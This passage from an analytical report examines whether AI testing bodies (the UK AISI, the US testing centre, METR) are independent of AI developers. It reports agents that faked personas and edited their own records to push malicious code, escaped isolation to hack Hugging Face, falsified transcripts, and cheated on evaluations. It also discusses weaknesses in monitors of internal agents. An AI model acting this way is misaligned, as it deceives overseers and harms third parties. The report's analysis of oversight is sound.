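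AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

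AISI named both companies' models, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A captured evaluator would have had strong reason to leave out the names or mention the episode only in a technical appendix.

The report is imperfect evidence of AISI's independence, because AISI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet. The agents had acted from its own systems, and it had to tell the people affected and GitHub, which hosted the software project. AISI also stressed that customers cannot buy the models in the form it tested and that it had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. These points were reassuring for the developers, but they were relevant to the risk, and AISI was just as open about its own mistakes. It had given some agents faulty instructions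 that made the task look impossible, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* may be better evidence, because no accident forced AISI to publish it. AISI reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, which no developer would choose to publicize. But AISI chose which findings to publish, and outsiders cannot compare them with the ones it kept private.

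Four weeks after the incident report, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The timing is the only evidence that this was punishment, which could make an evaluator more cautious. The White House's request explains the refusal at least as well, and Anthropic later published its own analysis of the incident alongside AISI's.

The incident does show that AISI, like much of the field, assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend, would not need to be told to leave real people alone. AISI therefore gave its agents no such instruction. Open internet access was also common practice in frontier evaluations, and AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. The shared assumption is weak evidence of cultural capture, like the blind spot that American regulators and companies shared before Three Mile Island, because nobody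 has shown that AISI got it from the industry. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to add live monitoring, and it plans to have METR review what went wrong.

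## The US government's AI testing centre

The American counterpart of Britain's AISI is a small office in the Commerce Department. The department created it in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. It has much less money than AISI, and politicians have intervened in its work far more openly.

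Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a change of purpose. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The 2026 name has less to do with the centre itself. On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

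Despite the name changes, the centre was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden, according to two people familiar with it cited in Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### A promotional mission and a small budget

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The department's main mission is to promote economic growth, so the centre is housed in a department with a promotional role, as AISI was in DSIT. The conflict is sharper in the American case because Commerce promotes the companies whose models the centre tests.

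The centre also has promotional duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This makes the centre more like the old Atomic Energy Commission than Japan's NISA, whose own job was safety. If the centre published evidence that an American model was dangerous, foreign governments would have a better argument for the regulation it is supposed to oppose. Nobody has shown that this conflict has changed any of the centre's findings.

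The centre's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it gives staff less reason to look for dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet.

The centre has a small budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI has about 200 people, so the American centre probably has fewer than 70.

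Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so its expertise gap, like AISI's, is mostly a shortage of people. That shortage may have limited what the centre found. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found, but the centre may have reported problems that the companies left out, or worked on some that were classified.

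### What the developers agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the centre in August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the government had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

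The agreements let the centre test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

Developers do not have to sign an agreement with the centre, and if it finds a problem, the developer decides whether to fix it. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements". The centre therefore depends on developers for access, as AISI does, although American developers have more reason to stay on good terms with the US government than with the British government.

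Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had preferred rapid innovation without guardrails. Commerce had deleted the announcement within six days. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The department gave no explanation. The agreements seem to have survived, since testing continued, but the deletion made it harder for the public to find out what the companies had promised.

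### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, then removed him within days. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

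Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started as director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days in the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, gave the same figure in a letter to Lutnick. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when Commerce picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. These accounts could describe the same few days, since people sometimes start work before finishing the paperwork. The more important disagreement is over whether the White House or the Commerce Department made the decision.

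A conflict-of-interest rule might also have kept Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models, which would have been a reasonable precaution against capture. But the administration does not seem to have been worried about ties to developers in general, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. The administration could have kept both men and barred each from handling his former employers' models. It reportedly objected to Burns because of his link to one company it disliked.

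Nobody has produced evidence that any of Anthropic's competitors asked for Burns's removal, though it may have pleased them. A more likely harm is that researchers at a company in political trouble will hesitate to apply to the centre, which needs to recruit from the few companies that build frontier models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had not come from a developer. Fall resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna's letter describes him as ousted too, but gives no details. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head, and in November it still had no permanent director.

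### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Developers could choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release, but the order did not require tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order also gave the main jobs to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

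A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that Trump had assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

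Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish as much as possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that open findings help researchers and companies outside government.

The halt was only partial. The centre finished assessing a Chinese model on 8 July and released its main findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On 23 July it published a joint evaluation with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests.

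These two reports are hard to reconcile with the security reason for the halt. Kimi K3's developer planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so the centre was pointing out the model's weak safeguards just before hackers could get copies. The officials may have been worried only about the strongest models, which were American, but the centre could have published a general finding about those too, without details that would help an attacker.

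American developers benefit if the government publishes the weaknesses of their Chinese competitors and keeps their own private, but that alone does not show that they wanted the halt. OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen the centre a week earlier, though it did not necessarily want harsher reports. Both earlier evaluations that Budd cited concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the halt may have kept few reports on American models from the public. Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which American companies had no obvious reason to want kept quiet.

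### How the government took two models offline

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, Lutnick, at Trump's direction, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government was imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was much harsher than publishing a bad review. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and works with it, had found a way around both models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem.

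The controls barred foreigners from using the models, and Amodei concluded that Anthropic would have to take them offline altogether. When he called Lutnick back to say so, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The models stayed offline for 20 days.

It is doubtful that the alarm justified this. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. An administration official in Axios' *They screwed us* accused the company of releasing the models despite knowing about the weakness. Other officials complained about the company's attitude. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

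Transformer concludes that the testing centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, although its staff seem to have tested the model a few days earlier and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor and former AI adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders.

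The centre mattered more when Anthropic tried to get the controls lifted. The company sent engineers to Washington, where the centre and the NSA told them that the first fixes were not good enough, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved them. The centre therefore had some say in when a release could resume, although it had no power to stop one. A lenient opinion would have helped Anthropic a great deal, but on this account the centre did not give one.

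Anthropic described the centre's opinion differently. In a statement quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, the company said the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both descriptions could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still had a hole that the government wanted closed. This would be easier to judge if the centre had published its own report.

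OpenAI also had to delay GPT-5.6 while its staff held daily technical talks with the government, which later let the release go ahead. For a few weeks the United States had something close to an approval regime for frontier models, but with no published criteria, deadlines or law establishing who should decide.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally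 to a White House office. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

The White House may have gained its influence earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before, around when Burns was removed. If so, Cairncross had already been invited to help run the centre when he took part in stopping its publications.

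Critics fear that the White House could make the centre soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls partly support this second view. The centre knew the models well in June but had little influence, partly because the people making the decision were elsewhere. If its officials work directly for Cairncross, he is more likely to hear their results before the government acts. Under that arrangement, they might have told him in June how common Amazon's method of bypassing safeguards was, and whether it justified taking two models offline.

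The White House cannot supply much money on its own, because Congress sets the budget. Members of the House wanted to give the centre more money through a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act, but House rules limited them to $20 million. The bill would also write the centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still choose who led it.

If the centre gains more influence inside the government, the public may also learn less from it. Cairncross could take the centre's advice seriously and still keep its reports secret. If the centre cannot publish, the only people it can persuade to act are the developer and officials who answer to the president.

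### Capture, political control or neglect?

The case for industry capture is that the centre's mission requires it to support American companies in foreign disputes over regulation, it depends on those companies for models, and it no longer publishes its reviews of their products. The administration's friendliness towards the industry makes this more worrying. But Carpenter and Moss require an effort by developers that plausibly caused the change, and most of what happened in 2026 lacks one. The halt to publication came from security officials, and Anthropic lost more than anyone from the administration's other actions.

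OpenAI's support for a stronger centre is weak evidence for or against capture. A company that wanted to avoid oversight might prefer a weak centre. But it might also want a respected federal tester to reassure the public, as Olney advised the railroads, or to help persuade Congress to block stricter state laws. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, was pushing for Congress to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Nobody has shown that OpenAI supported the centre for that reason.

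Political control explains more. Officials in or near the White House reportedly removed a director over his past employer, stopped the publications and then took charge of senior staff. This resembles the White House's takeover of the nuclear regulator, except that Congress had never made the testing centre independent. Rivalries among Trump's officials may matter as much as any policy. Bessent and Cairncross gained influence from the June order, while Lutnick's department, which housed the centre, lost influence.

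Companies can still benefit from political control, because an executive who can call a cabinet secretary has little need to influence the testers. Jassy's call to Bessent started the process that took Anthropic's models offline. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so the call was hardly a simple attack on a competitor, and there is no sign that Jassy asked for export controls. But it shows how a company's account of a technical problem could reach the president's advisers without much input from the government's specialists. If developers used that route to get favourable decisions, the public would be poorly protected even if the centre's staff were entirely honest.

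Neglect explains some facts that political control does not. The administration could have controlled the centre without underfunding it or leaving it without a permanent head. In February 2025, safety advocates were already protesting against reported plans to cut NIST (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). In July 2026, the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate security reviews and manage access to some advanced models. The centre was not on the list of participating agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

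But people in the White House cared about who ran the centre and what it published, and in September they wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI could. Officials probably wanted control over information about the most powerful models but did not much care whether the centre had the money and leadership to produce it. By October the centre was again part of the administration's plans for testing models before release, though it still could not require a test.

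## METR and other nonprofit evaluators

No minister can dismiss the head of a private nonprofit or order it to stop publishing, both of which American officials did to the government's testing centre in 2026. METR tests what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. Its peers include SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. These groups cannot compel a developer to do anything, so they depend on developers for models, information and time.

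### Money, access and time

METR reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for evaluating models or assessing developers' risks. However, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, and access to models. METR also uses these for its research and engineering, so a developer that cut it off would disrupt that work as well as its evaluations.

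In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre. It had earlier announced support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. If its donors have no large stake in a developer, this funding removes the simplest reason for METR to be lenient with developers.

Access is harder to replace. METR lists 15 reports on particular models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can test a commercial model after release without the developer's permission, but only with the access a customer has. Adan and colleagues cite research finding that customer access is not enough for many rigorous audits, and that people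 who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Evaluators also have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that developers and evaluators have published. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. It had ten days to reach preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If a worrying result arrives a few days before a launch, the evaluator has little time to confirm it and the developer has little time to fix anything.

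### What METR could see of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For these tests OpenAI supplied:

- the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, both through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model over the internet
- the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering
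- a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's software for coding agents
- updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk
- scores from other benchmarks, and accounts of incidents inside the company.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's internal systems, so it could not check whether training was making the models better behaved or only better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It thought no conventional pre-release test could settle this. It also had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about incidents.

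METR's main test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no estimate that METR considered robust. METR usually estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if it excluded those attempts.

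METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. When its own measurement failed, METR relied partly on figures from the company it was evaluating, as the NRA had at Hamaoka. The conclusion may well have been right, and METR explained what it was based on, so readers could discount it.

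OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it told readers that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and warned them not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". METR's frankness about this counts in its favour, but we can't tell from this case how OpenAI would have used its right on a harsher report, because this one ended reassuringly.

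### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor can examine things that are hard to assess through an API, such as how a company monitors the AI agents that work for its own staff. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this monitoring has become one of the most important things to check, because developers use their strongest models internally and several have had agents break out of test environments. They also argue that on-site work is safer for the developer, which doesn't have to send credentials or sensitive files to an evaluator with weaker security. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

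Charnock and colleagues identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. But the assessment involved only one person and covered only part of one company's monitoring, and METR's report described no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something.

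The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated system would score their work.

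OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. When they found gaps in the data, they asked for a fuller set, and OpenAI agreed to two extra visits, which extended the planned two days to six. Even so, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so the original records were not entirely trustworthy either.

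The investigation's scope was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain in detail how the agents had behaved, but could not assess how well OpenAI had acted. OpenAI published a broader report the same day, which the investigators had not seen in advance and had no mandate to check.

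OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that, after feedback from OpenAI, they had corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This is the nearest thing to documented influence by a developer on a nonprofit's findings, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test. Comments from people who know the facts often improve a report. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's comments softened this one against the public interest, and outsiders cannot check without the earlier draft.

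In the autumn, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks on a third assessment, testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. METR announced in October that the pair had found several new weaknesses. The embedded assessors found flaws each time, which is some evidence that they were trying. But a developer can welcome private bug reports and still dislike a public verdict on whether its safeguards are good enough.

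### Promises from the chief executives

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessment as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe. He offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to much less.

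Kalkar and colleagues see the disagreements over publishing findings as a threat to the independence of these arrangements. Developers have agreed to quite different terms. Charnock and colleagues describe most of the terms below, including those for METR's Frontier Risk Report, a 2026 study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Work | What the developer may do to the text |
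|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Review and approve it, with a legal right to block conclusions that rest on nonpublic information |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | No right of approval, though METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Redact secrets, including security-sensitive and commercially sensitive ones, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

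Amodei's terms are better than the ones OpenAI had in the summer, but their value depends largely on who decides what is commercially sensitive. A finding that a company's monitoring misses many dangerous actions could drive away customers, and the company might sincerely regard the details as confidential. METR (2026) tried one remedy when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions. Readers still could not see what was missing, but METR had checked whether the redactions were reasonable.

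Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place, when it happened and what it was for. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also make the published findings unrepresentative, since developers would be most tempted to block the worst ones. They recommend instead that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

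None of this binds a developer that has not agreed to it. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, voluntary assessments can embarrass the companies that take part while those that stay out avoid scrutiny. A company that finds an assessment painful could ask for a narrower scope next time or not renew the arrangement.

### The evaluators' own standards

Nonprofit evaluators have begun to agree on shared terms, which makes it harder for a developer to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and a group at Princeton University, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. In all its model assessments, SecureBio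 follows principles that build on AEF-1.

For embedded assessments, the forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. A developer must not make payment or any other reward depend on the result. METR easily satisfies the last condition because it refuses payment. Its two summer arrangements with OpenAI are harder to reconcile with full editorial control, because OpenAI could block or redact text that METR wanted to publish. METR seems to have accepted these terms to get access.

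The forum somewhat resembles INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, because all its members suffer if one becomes known for rubber-stamping. But the forum lacks the kind of backing INPO had from the NRC, and it cannot take anything away from a company that shops around for a lenient evaluator.

Developers are also working on evaluation standards. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, hoping to inform the emerging standards for how outsiders test models. The company has run many such tests and knows what makes them go wrong, so its advice is worth having. But publishing such advice is also the indirect route to influence that Wei and colleagues described. It would become a problem if lawmakers copied standards that treated what is convenient for developers, such as a short testing period, as a mark of quality.

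### Better access, closer company

Embedding is supposed to cure access dependence, but at the risk of making evaluators too familiar with the people they assess. So far, it has only partly cured that dependence. Wijk and colleagues could question how OpenAI had put its data together and ask for more of it, which the NRA did not do at Hamaoka until more than ten years after the first application. Evaluators on site can also compare what managers tell them with what engineers say and what the logs contain. But both companies decided which systems or events the evaluators would examine, so embedding gave the evaluators a much better view of only a small area.

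Assessments by invitation also create a selection problem because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer may be keener to invite evaluators when it expects good news. The Hugging Face investigation does not fit that pattern, since OpenAI invited outsiders to study a serious failure. But the attack was going to attract scrutiny anyway, and a company in that position has more to gain from inviting a credible outsider than a company whose problems are still secret.

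Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. One reason, which Charnock and colleagues explain using Apollo's work, is that a model may show deceptive behaviour partway through training and then stop showing visible signs of it. An evaluator who receives only the finished model could miss this. Even with better terms for the usual pre-release test, someone would still have to examine earlier versions of the model or get the developer to run the evaluator's tests on them.

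The embedded assessments so far lasted between six days and three weeks, too short for familiarity to produce the kind of attachment that the NRC worries about in its resident inspectors. The reports thank the companies and praise the arrangements. Wijk and colleagues, for instance, called their investigation an excellent precedent. Politeness to a host is weak evidence of bias, and evaluators who want other developers to grant access have a reason to be encouraging whatever they privately think. Amodei's promise of ongoing access will be the first real test of this risk, because the same evaluators could share an office with Anthropic's staff for years.

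Charnock and colleagues propose two rules borrowed from older industries. Evaluators could rotate between successive reviews and observe a cooling-off period before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

Both rules have drawbacks for a field this small. METR has sent only one or two people at a time, so with each rotation it would lose much of what it had learned about a developer. A cooling-off period could deter recruits, as it might at AISI. Charnock et al. therefore also suggest that the embedded evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings. This seems the most practical proposal because it keeps the embedded team's knowledge while letting someone more distant ask why a finding has become milder.

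The jobs that a cooling-off rule covers will also show whom it protects. Developers mainly worry that an evaluator will take their secrets to a competitor, so a contract drafted by their lawyers might bar evaluators only from joining competitors. To prevent leniency, the rule has to cover jobs at the company the evaluator assessed, but that company might want to remain free to hire the evaluator.

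### Do evaluators and developers think alike?

Rotation helps little if the replacement holds the same beliefs. Frontier AI also fits Kwak's description of where cultural influence should be strongest. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer from this work would be impractical, because so few people have the expertise.

In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community, which supplies part of that pool. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The community has strong roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. The researchers found close-knit networks that shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust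 and reputation, and they saw a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike. They also noted that a fairly small group had an outsized influence on policy.

Ahmed and colleagues studied a community, not the staff of particular evaluators, so their work doesn't show whether people at METR agree with people at OpenAI, or whether OpenAI caused any such agreement. It does suggest that reputation among peers matters a great deal in that community, and some of those peers may work at developers. An established profession might give evaluators a different group to belong to, as it does for accountants. However, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, as an emerging field.

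METR's reports show some of the shared thinking more directly. When METR assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, it used the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework as one of its yardsticks. An evaluator that uses a company's definition of danger can catch the company breaking its promises, but may not ask whether the threshold is set at the right level.

Yet some of these ideas may have passed from evaluators to developers. In September 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center, METR's team publicly recommended responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. By February 2025, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had published their own safety policies. If the companies adopted a framework that evaluators had encouraged, agreement between the two groups is hardly evidence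 that industry captured the evaluators, though it could still leave both with the same blind spots.

The usual reply to the charge that evaluators share developers' worldview is that evaluators tend to worry more about catastrophe. METR's record gives this some support. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with several parts of the reasoning. It thought Anthropic's alignment tests might be less sensitive than the company believed, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its work for the Frontier Risk Report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. In September METR's president, Chris Painter,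 gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. METR would probably have said less about these problems if it were anxious to please developers.

METR's overall verdicts, though, have been closer to the companies'. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misconduct was very low but not negligible, and it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's critical threshold. Both models may have been fairly safe, but agreement is less reassuring when the people who agree share assumptions. It would be useful for evaluators from a different background to review some of the same evidence.

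The reply also concerns how worried evaluators are, but other critics object to their choice of risks. Kalkar and colleagues complain that policymakers and evaluators have concentrated on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglected ordinary harms, such as an unfair system for screening job applicants. They warn of "ideological" as well as industry capture, and want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks need attention. They work for organisations that would gain from broader evaluations, but they are right that a developer faces no consequences for harms its evaluators never look for.

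The nuclear cases suggest two ways a shared worldview can go wrong. Japan's regulators found it awkward to prepare for an accident after years of promising that the plants were safe. METR is unlikely to have this problem, because its purpose is to take disaster seriously. But even sincere and strict evaluators, if they share the developers' assumptions about what a catastrophe would look like, could repeat the American mistake before Three Mile Island of studying the largest failures and neglecting smaller ones.

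METR also seems to believe, as developers do, that good-faith cooperation is the best approach for now. It wrote that it was very supportive of trying out third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship, and it relied on an informal understanding about how OpenAI would use its right of review. There is a good case for this, since developers might have refused formal terms, and METR would then have learned much less about their internal agents. But the NRA also began by trusting Chubu Electric to report honestly, and an informal understanding won't help an evaluator if a developer has something serious to hide.

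## Auditors paid by developers and licensed verification organisations

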